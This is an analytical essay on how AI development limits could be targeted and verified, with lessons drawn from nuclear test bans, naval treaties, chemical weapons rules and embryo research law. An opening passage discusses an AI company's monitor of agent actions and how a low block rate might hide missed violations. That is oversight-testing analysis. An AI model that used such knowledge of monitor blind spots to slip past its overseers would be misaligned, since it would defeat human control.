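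To measure automation, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from work records and internal messages in July. One Claude model studied how employees did the tasks, and another rated AI's role in them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). By this measure, AI led 26% of the work in August and did none of it fully autonomously. An outsider would need to check which tasks the company sampled and have people independently rate some of them, because the original ratings of AI's role came from an AI model.

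The figures on oversight are harder to interpret. Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August, or over 21,000 in total. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more checks, and about 50 of those reached a human reviewer. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses many violations. To tell the difference, evaluators could plant known violations and count how many the monitor catches.

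Anthropic also estimated that safety work used 6% of its research compute in one week of July, while AI-driven research used 12%, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports. The company decided what counted as safety work. A single week might be unusual, and if a limit depended on it, the company could pick a week that suited it. For a binding cap, evaluators would need records for the whole year and a definition the company couldn't change by itself.

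### Whistleblowers and incident reports

People inside a secret project may reveal it when sensors don't. Five of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include protection for whistleblowers. If each person who knows about an illegal project has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, a report that year is almost certain with 500 people, but the chance is only about 18% with ten. Small projects are therefore hard to detect through informers as well as through power use, and a government that punishes informers can make reports from large projects less likely too.

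Incident reports reveal failures that an inspector might never think to look for. But they arrive after the event, and only if the company notices the incident and decides it meets the legal definition. California's law didn't require a report on the hacking of Hugging Face. Incident reports can show that a safety duty failed, but a year without any doesn't show that a company stayed below a limit on compute or ability.

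### At home and between rivals

A government can order companies in its territory to keep records, question their employees and punish false statements. If customers split their work among several cloud providers, it can require all of them to report to the same office. The revoked US order took a step toward this by requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Domestic enforcement can therefore work with imperfect technology, provided the government has enough skilled staff and wants to find violations.

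Rival states have much less access. One country can watch another's data centers by satellite without permission, but flights require access to airspace, and electricity records require the utility's cooperation. Inspectors inside a data center might learn trade secrets, copy a model or discover military work. Even a host that is obeying the agreement therefore has good reason to restrict them, and those restrictions can also hide a violation.

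Checks that reveal little about the work are therefore especially valuable between rivals. A sensor that measures the current in a power cable exposes far less than access to the model's parameters would. Ansari also argues that equipment doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use. But the two sides would still have to agree on who builds the sensors and who examines them.

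Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyze how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what would happen after one found a violation. A court can order a company to hand over its records and then fine it, but a government that catches a rival violating the rules may have to persuade other countries without revealing its intelligence sources. The rival can also answer that the evidence is incomplete.

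## How earlier limits on weapons and research chose their targets

In the 1980s the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons above an agreed size, and the Soviet Union denied it. The two governments had agreed on the limit in 1974, but not on a reliable way to measure the size of a test. A treaty that limits AI training could lead to a similar dispute. Other agreements have limited the size of warships, the purposes for which people may hold chemicals, and the age of embryos in laboratories.

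### A number for nuclear tests

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It prohibits underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Each country uses its own instruments to check the other's compliance (FAS, *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, 1974).

American officials had considered other targets. In *Nuclear Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*, a White House memo from early 1974, Lodal wrote that a quota on the number of tests would be hard to verify because a country can set off several bombs at once. Under a complete ban, outsiders might have missed small tests. A limit on the size of tests was easier to check and let weapons laboratories keep working, though Lodal called it "essentially a cosmetic agreement with little real significance".

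The threshold test ban could have limited the seismic signal from nuclear tests, which foreign stations record directly. The Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission proposed a limit of magnitude 5.8 (*DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban*, 1974). But the signal is only a proxy for the yield. According to Lodal and Sonnenfeldt's *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*, a magnitude of 4.5 could come from 5 kilotons in hard rock or 50 in soft rock. A limit on the signal would also have rewarded countries for muffling their tests in underground cavities. Nixon accepted a limit on yield instead, provided that the Soviet Union supplied geological data and tested only at fixed sites (Kissinger, *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, 1974).

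Accounts differ on how the two sides arrived at 150 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the US arms control agency recommended 75, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised the figure after the defense secretary insisted on 150. The Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev writes in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that an American official told him the US military wanted 600 and Kissinger bargained it down. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* confirms only that Brezhnev accepted an American proposal of 150. In both accounts, the number depended largely on what the US military wanted to test. Seismologists could have monitored a limit of 75 as well.

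The limit did not take effect until March 1976, and Nixon had ordered his agencies to plan to finish essential tests above 100 kilotons before then. Van der Vink and Paine report that during the delay the United States tested prototypes at roughly two to seven times the coming limit. A compute ceiling announced two years in advance would give AI companies the same reason to hurry.

### Reading yield from a seismic signal

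To estimate yield, seismologists used a formula of the form

M = A + B log₁₀ q + correction

where M is the seismic magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants fitted to past tests. Because the scale is logarithmic, small errors in magnitude become large errors in yield. If B is 0.75, an error of 0.1 in M changes the estimated yield by about 36%.

The correction accounts for geology. Hot rock deep under the American test site in Nevada absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the cold rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, where the rock also transmits well, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

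In 1976 US Air Force analysts began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. Their scientific advisers agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, so as not to underestimate Soviet tests. Critics thought even this smaller correction was too generous to Moscow. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* accused the Carter administration of using it to avoid confronting the Soviets. From 1981 to 1990, the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

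The evidence favors the Soviet side. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best yield estimates above the limit. The same method put about as many American tests above it, and both patterns are consistent with compliance. Van der Vink directed that study, so the 1993 article isn't independent support for it. But Evernden and Marsh had also attributed incorrect claims of cheating to geology in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987).

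The estimates also had random errors. Officials described them as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings fall between half and double the true yield. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then have a 1 in 40 chance of reading above 300. Over ten tests, the chance of at least one reading that high would be about 22% for a country testing at 150 kilotons and about 74% for one cheating at 200. One high reading is therefore weak evidence of cheating, though a long series of readings can be convincing. AI inspectors would have fewer cases, because a company may carry out only a few very large training runs a year.

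### The 1988 experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests on site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten meters from the bomb and lower a cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable, and engineers estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. For a test near 150 kilotons, misjudging the distance between bomb and cable by one meter changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

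The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods could be about as accurate as CORRTEX if each country calibrated them with explosions of known yield. Seismic methods would also help detect secret tests, whereas CORRTEX works only where the host country has let foreigners drill. Checking a declared AI training run by repeating parts of it has a similar limitation, since it can't reveal a run the company never declared.

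In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to resolve the dispute, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. They planned two explosions that both sides would measure. These took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and in Kazakhstan on September 14, according to FAS. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekström (1989) used seismic data to estimate the Soviet explosion's yield at 113 kilotons.

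Estimates of the American explosion's yield fell on both sides of the limit, even with both teams at the site. CORRTEX measurements gave roughly 155 to 163 kilotons, according to van der Vink and Paine, while data from distant Soviet seismic stations gave 140. Timerbaev cites a later claim by the head of the Soviet team that the yield reached 180. The American ambassador insisted that it was clearly below the limit. The two countries had also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, so a reading of 155 did not cause a crisis.

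New protocols in June 1990 gave foreign inspectors access to test sites, rock samples and on-site measurements. The treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it. By then the limit mattered less, because more accurate missiles had made high-yield tests less important and designers had become better at predicting large yields from smaller tests. Compute thresholds become less effective in a similar way, but probably much sooner.

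Van der Vink and Paine, who favor a complete test ban, think the measurement dispute was largely a pretext. They quote a former Pentagon official who wrote in 1988 that some colleagues valued CORRTEX because arguing about it would delay further limits. If they are right, better instruments alone wouldn't have ended the dispute sooner. AI verification has an additional problem. Seismometers all over the world can detect a 150-kiloton explosion, but an inspector may need to enter a data center to learn what its chips are doing.

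### Battleships and what navies built instead

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the warships of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy by weight and gun size (His Majesty's Stationery Office, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1924). The five governments wanted to reduce the cost of competing, and battleships were the most expensive part. Battleships also took years to build and were hard to hide.

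| Type | Largest ship | Largest gun | Total for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) | 35,000 tons | 16 inches | 525,000 tons for the US and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons, with exceptions | 8 inches | 135,000 tons for the US and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, 60,000 each for France and Italy |
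| Other warships | 10,000 tons | 8 inches | none |

The limits on capital ships had a large effect. The American scrapping list included 13 unfinished ships, two of which the navy turned into aircraft carriers. With a few exceptions, nobody could start a new capital ship for ten years.

The treaty defined a ship's "standard displacement" as its weight when ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Navies that sailed long distances therefore didn't have to give up guns or armor to carry more fuel. But nobody could measure this weight directly on a ship in service, because it normally had fuel on board.

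The treaty provided for no inspections. Governments had to tell one another the dimensions of new capital ships and carriers, but not of cruisers they built for themselves. An outsider could estimate a cruiser's weight by calculating how much water its hull displaced. A hull that is 190 meters long and 20 meters wide, sits 5.2 meters deep in the water and fills half the volume of a box with those dimensions displaces just under 10,000 tons. If its true depth is half a meter greater, it displaces about 10,900. A naval attaché could judge the length from a photograph much more easily than the depth.

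Some countries took advantage of this. Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded the limit by more than 1,000 tons each. British dockyard staff found out in 1936, when one of the cruisers, the *Gorizia*, came to Gibraltar for repairs. By then Italy had been using the ships for several years.

The lack of a limit on total cruiser tonnage, shown by the empty cell in the table, caused more trouble than false weights. Negotiators had failed to agree on totals for smaller ships, and they took the 10,000-ton limit for each cruiser from a large British class, according to Naval Gazing (2018). Most existing cruisers were much smaller. With battleships capped, all five navies built new cruisers, known as treaty cruisers, up to the limit. The treaty also defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the small carrier *Ryūjō* to stay below that size.

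The 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps), signed in London, capped the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan. It also limited most submarines to 2,000 tons and 5.1-inch guns, and dropped size from the definition of an aircraft carrier. The treaty separated cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches from those with guns of 6.1 inches or less. Japan then built large cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each and later rearmed them with 8-inch guns.

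A further treaty in 1936 defined one category of minor warship by what it lacked. These ships could not carry guns above 6.1 inches or torpedo launchers, or be designed to exceed 20 knots, according to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. The treaty also limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but only if the other Washington countries joined, as an official print from the National Library of New Zealand shows. Japan refused, having already given notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

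The cap on battleships thus worked for more than a decade, while competition moved to ships it didn't cover. A cap on pretraining could similarly push AI companies toward reinforcement learning. But a limit on total tonnage also limited the size of a country's fleet, because each additional battleship had to be built. AI limits lack this advantage, because a developer can copy a trained model onto any suitable chips in minutes.

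### Chemicals judged by purpose

Limits on quantity work poorly for chemical weapons because a few kilograms of nerve agent can kill many people, while industry produces chlorine, a poison gas of the First World War, by the million tons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore restricts chemicals by purpose. Its Article II sets out the general purpose criterion, under which toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them are chemical weapons unless they are meant for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

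Quantities provide evidence of intent. Suppose an ink maker needs two tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, which is also used to make mustard gas, but buys 50 tonnes. An inspector can ask what happened to the other 48 without proving what the owner intended.

Inspectors can't visit everyone who has toxic chemicals, so the convention also lists certain chemicals in three schedules. The schedules determine what countries must declare and which sites inspectors routinely visit, but they don't define what counts as a weapon.

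| Chemical | Schedule | Peaceful use | Routine control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin | 1 | almost none | no country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total |
| Thiodiglycol | 2 | inks and dyes | declaration of plants handling more than one tonne a year |
| Phosgene | 3 | plastics | declaration of plants making more than 30 tonnes a year |
| Chlorine | none | water treatment | none under the schedules |

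Two episodes tested this arrangement. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and international investigators later concluded that its forces had dropped chlorine on towns from helicopters. Chlorine isn't on the schedules, so if they had defined chemical weapons, Syria could have argued that it wasn't one. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, which the schedules didn't include. Using it was already illegal, but no state had to declare it by name. Member states agreed in 2019 to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change ever made to the schedules.

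The exception for law enforcement was harder to control. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anesthetic into a Moscow theater where gunmen were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Member states didn't decide until 2021 that spraying such drugs at people is inconsistent with law enforcement.

Inspectors need the schedules to know where to look, but the schedules alone would have missed both chlorine and Novichok, which the purpose test covers. The purpose tests in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act also cover new technology without an amendment, but regulators can't infer intent from quantities as chemical inspectors can, because a hospital and an attacker could each need only one copy of the same biology model. A list of dangerous models would also be harder to write than a list of chemicals, because a chemist can identify a molecule exactly, while experts still disagree about what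 some models can do.

### Embryos and the fourteenth day

The 14-day rule limits embryo research by stage of development. In its best-known form, it bars scientists from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilization. An American ethics board proposed this limit in 1979, a year after the first birth from in vitro fertilization. A British government committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990.

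The 14-day limit on embryo research falls at about the time when the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks the future body's axis. After that an embryo normally can't split into twins, so some people regard it as the start of an individual. Biology didn't dictate the exact number, and the British committee that proposed it also heard a proposal for 17 days, when the nervous system starts to form. Mary Warnock, who chaired the committee, wanted a limit that was easy to apply, and anyone can count days. In Britain a regulator licenses and inspects laboratories, which must keep records of their embryos. Breaking the limit is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

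Cloning exposed a gap in the British law, which defined an embryo partly by fertilization. Scientists make a cloned embryo by putting the nucleus of a body cell into an egg, without sperm. In 2001 the High Court held that the law didn't cover such embryos, and Parliament hurriedly banned placing them in a womb. Higher courts reversed the ruling, reasoning that Parliament had meant to cover all live human embryos. In 2008 Parliament rewrote the definition.

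For decades the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab barely constrained researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for that long. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research took longer experiments off its list of forbidden work and allowed them after special review where national law permits. In late 2024 Britain's regulator supported an extension to 28 days, which would require a new law. A limit that is easy to accept while nobody can reach it may lose support once crossing it becomes useful. Limits on superintelligence could follow the same pattern, with far more money and military power at stake than in embryo research.

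A time limit counted from fertilization doesn't work for embryo models, because scientists grow them from stem cells, without sperm or egg. In 2023 an Israeli team made some that resembled embryos about 14 days old. Some models also skip early stages, so their age in the dish may indicate little about how developed they are.

AI limits have this problem too, since a developer can reach an ability by an unfamiliar route. Human embryos develop on nearly the same timetable, so day 14 marks about the same stage in each, but no amount of training compute corresponds to a fixed stage of AI ability.

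Australia's law covers some embryo models because it defines an embryo partly by its potential. The definition includes an entity that could develop to the stage at which the primitive streak appears, and in 2021 the national licensing committee decided that one type of model qualified. This definition doesn't depend on how scientists made the entity, but it is harder to apply than a count of days, because the surest way to find out whether a model can reach that stage is to let it develop that far. Similarly, the surest way to find out what an AI system can do is to build it.

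## Combining targets and moving the thresholds

A regulator can't thoroughly test every AI model that companies build, so most detailed proposals use several targets in order. A measure that is easy to check, usually training compute, determines which developers or models officials should examine. Capability tests then determine which safeguards a model needs, or whether its developer has to stop. Bans on particular uses apply to everyone, including people whose models officials never examined.

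Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year and a thorough test costs $500,000. Testing them all would cost $500 million, while testing only the 40 largest would cost $20 million. But if the compute filter selects 90% of the dangerous models and the tests identify 80% of those, the regulator finds only 72%. Bans on particular uses still apply to the other 28%, though mostly after someone has caused harm.

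Giving officials another way to select models for testing would recover some of these losses. If they could pick out half of the dangerous models that the filter missed, 95% of all dangerous models would reach the tests and the regulator would find 76% of the total. A British licensing plan by ControlAI goes further by also letting the regulator enforce prohibitions on specific dangerous behaviors in models below the licensing thresholds. The plan would require licenses for large-scale computing and for applications built on approved models.

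### Choosing the first filter

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds by what they measure: the developer, the cost of building the model, the model itself, or its impact. Laws in other fields use all four kinds. US workplace rules exempt firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping some injury records, and clean air rules require permits for plants that could emit more than a set tonnage. Product safety law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. The EU places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

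Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to start from the purpose of the rule. A rule meant to spare start-ups can be based on revenue or headcount, a rule against misuse on tests of the relevant ability, and a rule about disruption to society on the number of users. Practical limits come second but are serious. Nobody can count a model's users before its release, and the developer of a downloadable model may never know how many it has. Like Heim and Koessler, they accept compute only as a first filter.

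Compute was a better filter when most progress came from larger pretraining runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could track companies' use of scarce chips and energy and roughly predict the next model's capabilities from it. As more of the gains come from other methods, regulators need reasons other than compute to examine a model.

An annex to the EU's AI Act lists criteria for the European Commission to use when it considers designating a model below 10^25 FLOP. They include parameter count, dataset size, the cost and energy of training, benchmark scores, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Parameters, data, cost and energy mostly duplicate the compute figure, but benchmarks and user numbers could identify a small, efficient model that has become powerful or widely used. The Act's scientific panel can warn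 the Commission about other models, but outside experts are unlikely to notice one that only its developer has used.

### Triggers based on the company

California's SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a company revenue threshold. Developers above the compute threshold must publish a safety framework only if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) would base the trigger on the company alone. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and the trigger could instead count only spending on compute.

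A spending test avoids some awkward questions about which compute to count. A compute rule has to specify whether repeated work counts when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy. It also has to specify whether a large model's compute counts toward a small model that the company trains using a better architecture the large model discovered. States could answer such questions differently, so the same model might be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

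Duties on the whole company can also cover dangers that don't come from any single large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own tests, but together they could help someone make a weapon. A spy might also steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, which can make a safe product risky overnight by changing how they operate, whereas a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

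The best argument for regulating AI companies based on their spending may be that it gives them no reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities. If finding such an ability is what brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look.

Whether a company meets the trigger depends on accounting, though. Suppose a company buys $3 billion of chips and spreads the cost over five years. It would report $600 million a year, below the $1 billion trigger, but a law that counted the full price at the time of purchase would cover it. A company could also divide its research among subsidiaries. SB 53 combines the revenue of affiliated companies, and a spending test would need a similar clause.

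Small developers are the larger gap. Bommasani and colleagues warn that ordinary measures of company size could miss firms such as DeepSeek while covering huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending would exclude those huge companies, but it may still miss DeepSeek, whose total spending is hard for foreign regulators to check. A revenue test also misses a start-up that raises billions from investors and sells nothing. Both the spending and revenue tests can miss a state laboratory that has no sales and gets its chips and electricity from the government.

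These omissions matter less if the rule's purpose is to learn about new risks, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the main task for now. New abilities tend to appear first at companies that spend heavily. But a rule meant to keep a known dangerous ability out of everyone's hands must also cover developers who built it cheaply.

### Five ways to update a threshold

| Method | Real example | What can go wrong |
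|---|---|---|
| Number in statute | 10^26 operations in SB 53 | aging, since only the legislature can change it |
| Delegated power | the Commission's power to change the EU's 10^25 FLOP | delay, or capture of officials by the industry |
| Automatic indexing | US merger notification thresholds, tied to national income | dispute over what the index should follow |
| Expert panel | the EU's scientific panel | capture or disagreement among the experts |
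| Sunset clause | the 1994 US ban on assault weapons | a lapse when the legislature doesn't renew the rule |

Lawmakers can copy a compute threshold from one law to the next even as it becomes outdated. Maldonado traces the threshold of 10^26 operations to President Biden's 2023 order in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. California, New York and Illinois adopted the same figure, as did a draft federal law. Uniform rules are easier for companies to follow, but several legislatures would now have to correct the same number.

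Writing a number into a statute doesn't protect it from lobbying either. In 2010, Congress set the threshold for closer supervision of US banks at $50 billion in assets. It raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018, and Silicon Valley Bank was among those that had argued for an increase. The bank failed in 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. Its managers made serious mistakes, but the Federal Reserve's review found that lighter rules had also made supervision less effective.

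A regulator with delegated power can act faster than a legislature. The European Commission, for example, can amend the AI Act's threshold, although the European Parliament or the EU's governments can block a change within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. The Commission has kept the original figure so far.

Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that American judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and that they now expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions of major economic or political importance. An agency that stretched an old definition of "frontier model" to cover new systems could therefore lose in court. Congress could reduce that risk by stating that the agency may change both the numerical threshold and the metric it uses.

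Automatic indexing adjusts a threshold without requiring a new decision for each change. In 2000 Congress tied the thresholds for reporting mergers to national income, and the main one rose from $50 million to $126.4 million by 2025. Economists largely agree on how to measure national income, whereas estimates of how fast AI training efficiency grows range from 1.7-fold to sixfold a year. Over three years, an index based on the lower estimate would reduce a threshold of 10^26 operations to about 2 × 10^25, and one based on the higher estimate would reduce it to about 4.6 × 10^23. Companies would therefore have a strong interest in who calculated the index. An index tied to the largest training run would raise the threshold instead.

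Experts could weigh evidence that no formula includes, but many of those who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. The Trump administration is considering a self-regulatory organization for AI, according to Lawfare. The organization's rules would legally bind all frontier developers, and a developer could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body, but Lawfare argues that designing its governance carefully can prevent this. The EU's panel has less power to abuse because it can only send alerts, and the Commission decides. Independent experts can also be too cautious, as the US government's advisers on Soviet nuclear tests were in 1977.

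With a sunset clause, opponents of a rule only have to prevent a vote to renew it. The assault weapons ban had a ten-year limit and ended in 2004 when Congress didn't renew it. Legislators could reverse this advantage by making the rule permanent and letting its threshold expire instead. For example, a compute threshold could fall to a tenth of its level every two years unless the legislature voted to keep it. That tenfold cut would slightly outpace efficiency growth of 2.8-fold a year (about eightfold over two years) but fall far behind growth of sixfold a year (36-fold over two years).

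Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, write a definition based on dangerous abilities and update it regularly. Like any test of ability, the definition would apply only once a developer had trained the model.

### Unacceptable risk and a power to stop

All these methods assume that somebody has decided how much risk is too much. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts the lack of such a decision first among ten gaps in Britain's AI rules. Britain has no official definition of acceptable harm and no risk thresholds. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers, to set them rather than leave the choice to companies.

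The committee also wants the state to be able to restrict or halt the deployment of a model. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it isn't a regulator and depends on companies to cooperate. If the institute considers a model dangerous and the company disagrees, nothing guarantees that anyone will act. The committee lists controls on training and internal use as a separate gap, along with stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as downloadable models.

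A power to stop works badly without a definition of unacceptable risk, because companies can't tell what would lead officials to use it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal AI law, reports that the United States already has this problem, with the Trump administration regularly preventing releases of frontier models on criteria it hasn't specified. If officials had a definition but no power to stop, they could establish that a model was too dangerous but could do nothing about it.

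The British government is reluctant to legislate. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued in the autumn that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the data centers and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thinks this overstates the law. Developers may train on material they own or have licensed, and those who use other material mainly risk a lawsuit from its owners. Prime Minister Burnham spoke of starting "a new conversation about AI" when the committee's chair questioned him on November 30, according to *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

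### One developer under every kind of rule

Suppose a company in California pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP on 5,000 H100 chips, then uses another 4 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning. If the chips run at 40% of peak speed, pretraining takes about 47 days and the whole run about 70. Tests then show that the model performs as well as the best public model and can break into well-defended networks by itself. The company earns $2 billion a year, spends $1.5 billion on AI research and has never trained a larger model. Only its own staff use the new model, and they use it for research.

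| Rule or proposal | Does it apply? | From when | Whose evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company test of $1 billion in AI spending | yes | before training | the company's accounts |
| MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP | yes, the run breaks it | day 6 | chip monitors and inspectors |
| Limit on pretraining loss | probably not | day 47 | an auditor's test on agreed text |
| Sanders and Casar's pause at 10^25 operations | yes, if reinforcement learning counts | day 59 | the company's compute records |
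| Ceilings of 10^27 FLOP | no, but oversight starts at 10^25 | day 59 | compute records |
| EU duties above 10^25 FLOP | probably not without a release | day 59 if the company plans one | the company's compute estimate |
| California's SB 53 | no | never | the company's compute estimate |
| Ban on anything stronger than the best public model | no, the model only equals it | after testing | shared benchmark results |
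| IDAIS red line on cyberattacks | yes | after testing | the company's own tests |
| Sanders and Casar's ban on precursors | yes | after testing | the company's own tests |
| Waiting period before research use | yes, if the model is much better than its predecessor | after testing | internal logs |
| EU bans on particular uses | no | only after a forbidden use | complaints and investigations |

Only the European and Californian rules in the table are law, and neither imposes duties on this model while the company uses it only for research. According to the AI Act's recitals, the European research exemption doesn't cover internal work that is essential to a product the company sells or that affects people's rights. If the company started using the model to write the software behind its products, the Commission could argue that the Act's duties applied.

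The rules that apply during training rely on compute records, which contain nothing about hacking. The rules on hacking rely on the company's own tests and apply only after the model is finished and could already have been stolen.

### Changing one fact at a time

If the company releases the model in Europe, the EU presumes that it poses systemic risk and the duties apply, while California would still require nothing. The company could try to rebut the EU's presumption, but its own benchmark results would weaken its case.

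If reinforcement learning takes only 1 × 10^24 FLOP and works just as well, the total drops to 9 × 10^24. The EU's presumption and the American pause no longer apply, though the model is exactly as good at hacking. After a release, the Commission could still designate the model based on its benchmark scores.

If the company doesn't test for hacking, nobody has evidence that the model crosses the red line or has the forbidden precursor. The spending test still covers the company, so a regulator with the right powers could order it to test for hacking.

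If the company had once trained another model with 2 × 10^26 operations, SB 53 would require it to publish a safety framework. But the law requires the framework only for models above the compute threshold, so the smaller model would apparently be exempt unless the duties applied company-wide.

If the developer is a start-up that spends $60 million a year, the $1 billion test no longer applies, and the other results stay the same. At $2 an hour per chip, the run costs about $17 million, which such a start-up could afford.

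If the company is in London, the AI Security Institute can ask to examine the model, but the company may refuse. The power over deployment that the committee wants might not help either, because the company hasn't deployed the model to customers. Officials would also need the controls on internal use.

If an employee uses the model to steal a hospital's records, the police can prosecute under ordinary computer crime laws. The EU's list of forbidden AI practices doesn't include hacking.

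If a government laboratory trains the model for its military, the EU's AI Act doesn't apply, and there are no company accounts to examine. Foreign governments would need spies or a treaty with inspections to detect the training. Satellites might not help, since 5,000 H100s draw only about five megawatts, probably too little to stand out from the air.
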